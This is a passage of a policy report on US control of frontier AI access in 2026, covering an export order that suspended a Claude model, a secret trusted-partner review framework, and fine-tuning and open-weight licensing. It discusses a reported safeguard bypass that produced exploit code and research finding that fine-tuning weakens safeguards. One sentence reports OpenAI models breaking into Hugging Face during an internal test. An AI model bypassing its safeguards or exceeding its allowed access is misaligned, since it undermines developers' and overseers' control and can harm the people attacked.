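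Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, found the government's authority plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, which had access to the letter, was more skeptical, and its objections to treating access as a release seem strong. No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the 2018 act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It dropped the case once it could use Fable 5 again (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

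### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to an older version of Claude. Finding out where they needed to switch was harder, because a company might use Fable 5 through its sales software or coding tools without any employee choosing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace all such connections and check which foreign employees and contractors could use them.

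Security teams lost the most, because an older model was less likely to find the same flaws. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration on June 14 that it had taken the best models from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes a warning from Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, that the restriction would shorten defenders' head start over attackers. Anthropic expected this head start to last 6 to 12 months, and eighteen days is a significant part of that.

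Foreign governments found that their access depended on Washington as well as on Anthropic. The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation with Anthropic, but the order blocked that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and cited it in arguing for European models. Such models would reduce the risk of another cutoff but also give the United States less control over who has these capabilities.

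### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's first statement described a few simple, previously known flaws. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the Amazon report sound somewhat more serious. But it also said that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because none can make a model completely resistant to bypasses.

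Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and they don't fully address the government's concern. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. Even if the flaws in the Amazon report were minor, the bypass was evidence that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to offer without them. An official might reasonably want the model offline until someone found out how extensive the failure was.

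The remedy addresses that concern less well. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more legitimate coding requests. The filter does little against a bypass that nobody has found yet, and Anthropic expects people to eventually find a much broader one. The promises to monitor and report misuse are therefore probably more useful than the filter, but Anthropic could have made them while Fable 5 stayed online.

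Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing such models. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards might still be too weak for this model, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department needed to explain why an immediate shutdown was justified when its own experts had rated the safeguards so highly.

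An agreed severity scale would make such a decision easier to defend, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily it can be discovered. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The companies drafting the scale would benefit if it rated most bypasses as minor, so the government would still have to decide for itself what score justifies taking a model offline.

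## Government selection of trusted partners: Executive Order 14409

The government had tried to influence who could use Anthropic's strongest models before the June export order. In April 2026 the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to offer Claude Mythos Preview to about 70 more organizations. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organizations that get early access to a model. Officials have been clearing partners since late June, but they haven't published the names, the criteria or the framework for the process.

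### The April objection

About 50 organizations already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, including the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. An administration official told Bloomberg anonymously that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 companies, which would have raised the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

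The White House opposed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model, reportedly because of concerns about security and computing capacity. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) noted that Anthropic was already investigating how a small group from a private online forum had got into the model. Officials also feared that new users would slow down the government's own work with Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* relays a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic had signed deals for more, but it would take time to come online. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

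Security is a proper concern for a government because a leak would mostly harm people with no say in Anthropic's decisions. The capacity argument is weaker. It amounts to one customer asking the supplier to turn away others, and the government could have paid for reserved capacity instead. A government that selects partners and also wants to use the model has its own reasons to keep the list short. The argument was also awkward for an administration that had ordered its agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products.

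After several weeks of talks with the government, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. The White House evidently hadn't objected to the number itself, but neither side has explained what changed.

### What the order provides

Anthropic announced that expansion on June 2, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order deals with access to models mainly in section 3, which gave several departments 60 days to set up two things.

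Executive Order 14409 called for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and other officials. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

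One reason to keep the benchmark secret is that a developer that knew the tests could train its model to score just below the threshold. But without knowing the benchmark, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned that officials could widen or narrow the scope of the review without telling the public or consulting anyone.

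The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether their models are covered, give the government access to covered models, and "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners".

The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before a model's release "to other trusted partners", though press reports often describe this as a review before public release. A developer that planned to give its partners a model on September 1 might therefore give it to the government on August 2. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so they could have it a week or six months early.

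| Question | In the order | Not in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified cyber threshold, as determined by the NSA's director | The threshold, or a way to contest the decision |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | What happens if officials find a problem or want more time |
| Who selects partners | The developer and the government together | Who prevails if they disagree |
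| Which partners | Those whose access would promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure | Selection criteria, an application process, a limit on numbers, an appeal |

The last row matters most to companies that want access. Almost any technology company could claim to serve the purpose of promoting secure innovation, and the order has no test of an applicant's security, ownership or need. It also contains the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company left off the list can't sue on the basis of the order itself.

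Section 3 cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the order expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

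### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

The government was approving customers before the framework existed. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI started with about 20 and didn't name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the administration's request. It said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, particularly if combined with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI might therefore have started with a small group anyway, but it would presumably have chosen the group itself. It complied but objected to the process, and said it expected to make the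 model more widely available within weeks.

Hours later, the government let more than 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, about five times as many as could use Sol. Two weeks earlier, officials had considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to restrict. More organizations probably got access to Mythos 5 because Glasswing had already supplied a list of vetted users. If so, the number of partners depended more on the available paperwork than on how dangerous each model was.

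Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, without a law, a process or oversight. Her description was accurate in June, when officials still had more than a month to write the process the order called for.

### The July report and the denial

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would now have to explicitly approve Anthropic's partner list for Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays the report and a White House official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

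The official's statement doesn't quite contradict CNBC's report, and it could be true even if the White House checked every name on both lists. Approving a release means deciding whether a developer may offer a model at all, while CNBC's sources described approving the customers who get it early.

CNBC's source connected the change to GOLD EAGLE, which the White House had launched that week. The program is a clearinghouse where the government and companies share information about software flaws and coordinate fixes. The order provides for it separately from the trusted partners, but officials who know which flaws haven't been fixed should have a good idea of who most needs a strong model. The White House didn't name the participants in GOLD EAGLE either, or publish the terms on which they joined.

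### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. Asked about the contents, the official said the administration would not "broadcast them to everyone" just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

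The next day, government staff went through the framework with a group of companies at the White House. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Companies that weren't invited didn't learn what was in the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies would receive the details.

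Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are as close to release as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration then review the models. During the review, each model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

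The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model than by testing an early version. But by then the developer has booked data centers and promised the model to customers, so each day of delay is expensive. The developer is most exposed to hold-up at this stage, because officials can ask for changes or different partners when it is least able to object. A preliminary review a few months earlier would give the developer time to fix problems or contest a request.

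Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access during the review. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework controls companies' internal use of their unreleased models, which most proposals omit. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test the month before.

Open models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. A list of trusted partners makes little sense for a model that will soon be public. But a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, since nobody can recall published weights. American reviews wouldn't restrain Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open models, and the administration may have exempted open models for that reason. That doesn't explain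 why American models are exempt too.

### The lawsuit over disclosure

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework, the participants' names and the program's legal basis. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than the standard 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) points out that the order makes only the benchmark and threshold secret, and that the group wasn't asking for those. The group also wanted a fast ruling, and its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that each new model goes through rules that the public can't examine in time to matter.

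The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. But on October 30 the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that the government had to provide describing each record.

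| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming cleared partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

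The 28 messages are the best available evidence on the dispute in July. The government describes them as identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access", and says the names come from confidential customer lists that the National Cyber Director's office received. Developers seem to propose customers and officials seem to clear them, much as CNBC's sources described. The messages average more than two a week, so this was routine rather than one emergency decision in June. The index doesn't show whether officials ever struck a name from a developer's list, which would be the clearest sign of how much power they use.

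The claim that the national security exemption covers the framework itself is harder to reconcile with the White House's account in August. The exemption covers only properly classified information, and a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, or the official may have been speaking loosely. A court could read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemption applies.

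The government's answer on legal authority is also odd. When the group asked for records identifying the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government cited only the draft from May, which includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government may well not need a statute to run a voluntary program, but it would need one to punish a company for staying out.

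Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November, and the framework apparently remained secret in early December. The administration had meanwhile turned to a voluntary accord on safety controls, which six technology companies signed on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a lighter approach than the June order. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. On December 3 officials met the signatories to set deadlines, including the end of 2026 for hiring an outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord concerns how developers control their own models, so it doesn't replace the trusted-partner list.

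### Getting on the list

Companies want to be trusted partners even though they don't know how to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank that gets a model early can look for flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool, and a software company can build products its rivals can't yet match.

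Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* advises interested companies to approach the government carefully, because officials may ask them for sensitive information and continuing cooperation. If the partners come from developers' customer lists, a company would probably do better to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI first.

This route favors companies that already buy a lot of AI. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these institutions are likely to be among a frontier developer's important customers. If the government selected partners itself, it could add them, which may be the most useful thing it could do that developers are unlikely to do on their own. Nothing in the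 index suggests that the government has done so.

### What the government knows that developers don't

The best argument for government selection is that intelligence agencies know things about applicants that no developer can find out. The NSA might know that a foreign service has broken into a telecommunications company's network, or that an investor in a security startup is a front. Either company could pass any check that Anthropic or OpenAI runs. A similar concern, about a South Korean company's links to China, reportedly prompted part of the June export order.

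The argument supports a government veto better than it supports secret criteria. Officials could let developers choose partners and step in only when they know something damaging about one. The criteria needn't be secret either. For security clearances, the US government publishes the standards for judging applicants and lets them appeal a refusal, while keeping its intelligence about them classified.

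The government can also track applicants across developers. An attacker whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, which may never hear about the rejection. Suppose three developers each stop 90% of malicious applicants. If their mistakes are independent, an attacker who applies to all three gets into at least one 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A single government check that also stops 90% of malicious applicants would admit that attacker 10% of the time.

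By the same arithmetic, a single check is more likely to shut out honest applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three developers would reject an honest company only once in a thousand times (0.1³), while the single check would reject it once in ten, leaving it nowhere else to apply. The real difference is smaller because developers ask for similar evidence and so tend to make the same mistakes. Central selection still makes an appeal more important, and the order doesn't provide one. Developers could get part of the benefit of central selection without the government if they told each other about customers they had caught misusing a model, but not about everyone who failed a check.

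Supporters could add that an elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide who gets a dangerous tool first. The Pentagon made a similar point when it rejected Anthropic's restrictions. The argument is serious but less persuasive when voters can't see whom the government chose or why.

### Favoritism and smaller firms

Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether partners get access on merit or through influence. It adds that the administration has a record of playing companies off against one another and has retaliated against an AI company before. A federal judge in California found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic.

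There is no public evidence that favoritism has affected the list. The administration cleared more than 100 of Anthropic's partners while it was fighting Anthropic in court, which suggests it wasn't simply using the list to punish opponents. The list still creates an opportunity for favoritism, because early access is worth more to a company when its competitors don't have it. A company that hopes to stay on the list also has a reason not to criticize the people who control it.

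The administration's main reply is confidentiality. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House argues that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information. It withholds the partners' names on the grounds that the customer lists are confidential. These are decent reasons to withhold the benchmark and some names, since attackers could use a published list to choose whose accounts to steal. They don't justify withholding the criteria, the number of partners or how often officials refuse a partner, because none of these would identify a customer. Many companies also publicize their membership in Glasswing and Daybreak, so not every name can be sensitive.

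Smaller developers also complain that their largest competitors have read the rules and they haven't. More than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy could entrench the biggest laboratories, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument. Most smaller companies don't have a covered model today and so have nothing to submit, as the administration could point out. But a company that hopes to build one next year needs to plan for secure storage, access logs and a month's delay, as OpenAI and Google already can.

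The exemption from review could help or hurt open-model developers. Nolan notes that it might help them catch up. But the developers worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that the government has examined, and some aren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

Sacks, who had backed the April objection on capacity grounds, was critical by July. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, arguing that other countries wouldn't follow America's rules. One benchmark doesn't show that Kimi K3 was as good at hacking. But if attackers can download a comparable model, keeping an American one from most defenders does more harm than good, and the list should expand quickly. A fixed end date for early access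 would force officials to justify any extension.

### How voluntary the scheme is

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The administration says companies can decline to take part. No developer is known to have declined and then released a covered model, so nobody outside the government knows what would happen if one did.

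According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the export order in June. The shutdown that followed lasted 18 days, less than the 30 days a review can take, but Anthropic's customers were already using the models. Developers know about this, and would reasonably prefer a planned delay before launch to a sudden shutdown afterwards. That preference gives them a reason to accept review even if officials don't threaten them.

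Developers may have reasons besides fear to join. A developer that has its partners cleared can share the blame if one of them misuses the model, and the largest companies helped shape the rules. The scheme may be a reasonable bargain for them, but their customers and the companies that were never on a customer list had no part in it.

The voluntary label also makes the government's decisions harder to challenge. An applicant for a compulsory license would normally receive a formal decision and could ask for the reasons, but a customer removed from a developer's list by an official may not know it had been proposed. Without a new law, the government could tell the developer why it removed a customer and let the customer respond. Where the details are classified, it could give the reasons in general terms.

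## Permission to fine-tune: hosted services and open-weight licenses

Most members of Glasswing and Daybreak use a model as its developer built it. Other organizations want to change the model, for example to make it follow their house style or correctly interpret their trade's vocabulary. They can use hosted fine-tuning, in which the developer or a cloud company trains and keeps the adapted model, or download an open-weight model and train it themselves under a license.

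Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the customer doesn't intend it. Letting someone fine-tune a model may therefore also let them use it with fewer restrictions. Developers sometimes reduce refusals on purpose. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.4-Cyber, but it did the training itself and then chose the users.

### What a host can check

OpenAI has offered two main kinds of hosted fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads at least ten example prompts with good answers, and OpenAI trains the model to answer similarly. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

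OpenAI set very few conditions for licensing customers to fine-tune its models. When it opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its reasoning model o4-mini, it accepted only verified organizations, while any paying developer could fine-tune the small GPT-4.1 nano, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. To verify an organization, someone had to submit a government identity document. OpenAI didn't rank applicants or limit their number.

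OpenAI relied more on checking the data and the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, an automated system screens the customer's files before reinforcement training starts. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from use. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers can find out which categories failed so that they can retrain. Giving customers this information is much more helpful than Daybreak's identity check, which gives no explanation. It is also reasonable if most failures are accidental, as when a crime publisher's training examples are full of violence.

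None of the 13 categories is specifically for cyberattacks or biological weapons, although the one for illegal acts may cover some of these. The categories are probably adequate for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but they would be a weak check on a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity.

The host can also be a different company from the developer. When Amazon offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, it promised to train a separate copy that only the customer could access. This protects confidential data, such as a bank's records, but Anthropic presumably had to rely on Amazon to notice if someone trained a dangerous variant.

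### Who could fine-tune what in late 2026

None of the three largest American developers seems to offer ordinary customers fine-tuning of its most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have been phasing out fine-tuning, and Google offers it for a cheaper line of models.

OpenAI launched its self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. The company was still promoting fine-tuning in 2025. Tessl, which sells tools for programmers, quotes OpenAI as comparing a GPT model to "a store-bought suit" and calling fine-tuning "the tailored option".

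On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also stopped new training by organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training from January 6, 2027. In June they could fine-tune three sizes of GPT-4.1 and use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini. OpenAI listed no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model for either method.

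Tessl says the closure happened because frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning. This is plausible, because a model that follows long instructions well can often adopt a house style without fine-tuning. Safety may also have been a factor, since every fine-tuned variant needs its own tests, and a stronger model would need more demanding ones.

Anthropic offered fine-tuning through Amazon. In November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* described Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Claude 3 Haiku was then Anthropic's most compact model. In June 2026, it was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which gave only one region where customers could train it. That entry was out of date, because Amazon had classed the model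 as "Legacy" in that region in March, which rules out new fine-tuning. Amazon shut the model down there on September 10, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

Google is the main exception. On November 20, it made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The notice mentions no special approval, although the same notes clearly mark products that need it, such as the cyber version of Gemini 4 Neon, which Google restricts to customers on its Fairwind Program allowlist. Google therefore appears to let customers train a Flash model without the screening it requires for a model with fewer refusals. Its November announcements of the stronger Gemini 4 models don't mention fine-tuning.

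| Developer | Most recent models open to fine-tuning | Who may start new training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, as of June 2026 | Customers that have recently used a fine-tuned model, until January 6, 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, from November 2026 | Google Cloud customers, with no allowlist mentioned |
| Anthropic | Apparently none since Claude 3 Haiku | Apparently nobody through Amazon's standard service |

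The table covers standard services only. A large enough customer can negotiate for more, as Apple did when it adapted Gemini.

OpenAI's 2026 fine-tuning rules favor existing customers. Under these rules, a hospital that stopped using its fine-tuned model for two months lost the right to train another, though it had become no more dangerous. Microsoft, which hosts some of OpenAI's models, used a similar rule. It gave companies until March 31, 2026, to become fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and expected to be the only provider of that service from April. These rules make sense for closing a product gradually, but they don't screen customers for safety.

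### A model that the customer cannot keep

Because the host keeps the weights, it can withdraw a fine-tuned model for reasons unrelated to the customer. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base models. It will shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, so an eligible customer could fine-tune it on January 5 and lose the resulting model nine days later.

OpenAI announced that date on October 14, three months ahead, although its current policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. With less notice, a customer may not recover what it spent on training data and tests. If a company spends $60,000 preparing a variant that saves $10,000 a month, it needs six months to recover the cost. If it finished the variant on the day of the announcement, it would recover only half in the three months left.

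Some customers have found no replacement ready for a fine-tuned model that is due to shut down. One company, which ran its product on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on a Google forum. Google planned to shut that model down on June 17, 2026, and the company could find no Gemini 3 model to fine-tune in its place. By June, Google offered reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only through a test version of its interface.

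Access to early versions can also depend on whether the customer has a sales contact. In *Allowlist request*, Dev_Team1 asked Google to let it fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a live interview product. It had its data ready and said it could get no further with better prompts. The reply was to contact its sales representative, if it had one, or try another forum. This is negotiated selection on a small scale, and it puts startups without a sales representative at a disadvantage.

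The host also sets the price. Since Gemini 3, Google has charged 1.5 times the base model's price for using a fine-tuned one, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Fine-tuning can shorten prompts, since the customer no longer has to repeat long instructions. At that price, if input and output tokens fall in the same proportion, they have to fall by more than a third before the customer saves money. A customer may still pay more for better answers, but it can't move the fine-tuned model to a cheaper host.

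A second host would limit this kind of hold-up. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts down its own. But Microsoft can do that only because it has an unusual license to OpenAI's models, and the customer would have had to sign up by the deadline.

### What open-weight licenses require

A company with its own copy of the weights doesn't face these shutdowns. Its obligations come from the license, and licenses differ a good deal.

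Meta's Llama licenses are the best-known restrictive open-weight licenses. Most people and companies can use the models for free, including commercially. But if a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released a version, the company must request a separate license to use it, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Very few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta. Only the user count at release matters, so a company that passes 700 million a year later can keep using that version but would have to request a license for the next one.

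This threshold protects Meta's business but doesn't screen for danger, since a small criminal group qualifies automatically while a company as large as Apple must request a license. Meta addresses misuse in a separate policy, which bans many uses, including violence, fraud, espionage and military use. The policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, also denies the license to companies and individuals based in the European Union, though Europeans may use products that others build with the model.

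In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its military ban, opening Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It then extended the exception to several allied governments. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned a similar restriction, but Meta waived its own for these users and was not running a hosted service for them.

Permissive licenses impose few conditions. The MIT license, which the Chinese company DeepSeek chose for its R1 model in 2025, lets anyone use, alter and sell the work as long as copies include the copyright notice. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, which is similar but also grants patent rights. Anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses those rights.

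Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under the MIT license, with one extra condition for large businesses.

| License | Who needs separate permission | Banned uses | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Companies above 700 million monthly users | A long list, including military use | Display "Built with Llama"; start the names of derived models with "Llama" |
| Kimi K2.5 | Nobody | None | Display the model's name if a product exceeds 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
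| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | Nobody | None | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Nobody | None | Keep the copyright notice |

Google has moved toward more permissive licensing. In the terms for earlier versions of Gemma, its family of open models, it reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it could hardly do so when people ran the models on their own computers rather than on Google's servers. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 license.

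None of these licenses requires anyone to test a fine-tuned model before using it. Whoever alters the weights decides how much testing to do, although EU law places duties on some companies that modify a model heavily.

### Whether anyone enforces the licenses

Enforcement has been weak, and there is no well-known court ruling against a company for breaking an open-weight license. Three episodes suggest why.

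In February 2023, before it introduced its open licenses, Meta offered the original LLaMA model to researchers and screened each applicant. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices, including to the software site GitHub, but copies kept circulating, so the screening no longer controlled who could get the model.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that its policy prohibited this use. It had no practical way to stop the researchers, because they already had the weights and were unlikely to comply with a California court. The ban had mainly restrained organizations that take contracts seriously, such as American defense contractors, which had good reason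 to wait for Meta's permission. Meta gave them permission a few days later.

The third episode was about credit. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5. After a user spotted "kimi" in the model's internal name, Cursor acknowledged the source and called the omission a mistake. Cursor had announced annualized revenue of more than $1 billion the year before, or over $80 million a month, well above the threshold at which the license requires displaying the Kimi name. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorized commercial arrangement through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, so there may have been no breach. Publicity settled the matter within days, but it might not have if the internal name had been less revealing.

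A developer that did sue might have trouble in court. American copyright law protects works by human authors, and it is unsettled whether model weights, which a computer produces in training, qualify. If they don't, the developer has to rely on the license as a contract. Someone who accepted the terms before downloading the model would probably be bound by them, but someone who got a copy from a third party could argue that they never agreed to them.

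The conditions still have some value. Large companies usually have lawyers who read licenses, and a buyer or investor may refuse a product with a doubtful one. Conditions about credit and competition are therefore fairly likely to work, because they apply to such companies. Bans on criminal use are much less likely to work, since anyone planning a fraud is already prepared to break the law.

### The case for open licensing

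Open weights make it much easier to enter the market. Sarvam could build its first large model on Mistral Small without asking Mistral for permission. Small companies can also now get help with the technical work. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) reports that Amazon added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and eleven other open-weight models to a service in which it manages the machines. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a similar service for models such as Llama.

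They also make a customer less dependent on any one supplier. On September 30, 2026, AWS classed several Llama models as Legacy, which ended new fine-tuning of them on Bedrock, much as it had for Claude 3 Haiku. A Llama customer could download the model and repeat the training elsewhere with the same data, whereas a Claude customer had to start again with a different model. Having a downloaded copy also protects customers against government orders. The June export order cut off Fable 5 within hours for users around the world, but it could not have cut off a model they had already downloaded.

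A company that runs a large model itself gains independence, but it needs expensive chips and people who understand them. The best open models have also usually been weaker than the best closed ones, though Kimi K3 narrowed that gap in July.

Outside scrutiny is the other main benefit. Researchers can examine open weights directly and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners will be able to repeat an experiment on GPT-4.1 after the model is shut down. This scrutiny is limited because most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, and the weights alone rarely show where a behavior came from.

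### The case against, and OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer screen who uses the model or take it back. Monitoring by cloud companies helps only a little. Amazon could refuse to fine-tune an open model for a suspicious customer, but the customer could rent chips from another company.

Hosted services are getting better at enforcing their rules against individual users. In November, Google began letting companies that build products on Gemini attach an anonymous label for each end user to their requests. Google can then trace a violation to one person and is less likely to suspend the whole project. An open-weight developer can't do this because it never receives the requests.

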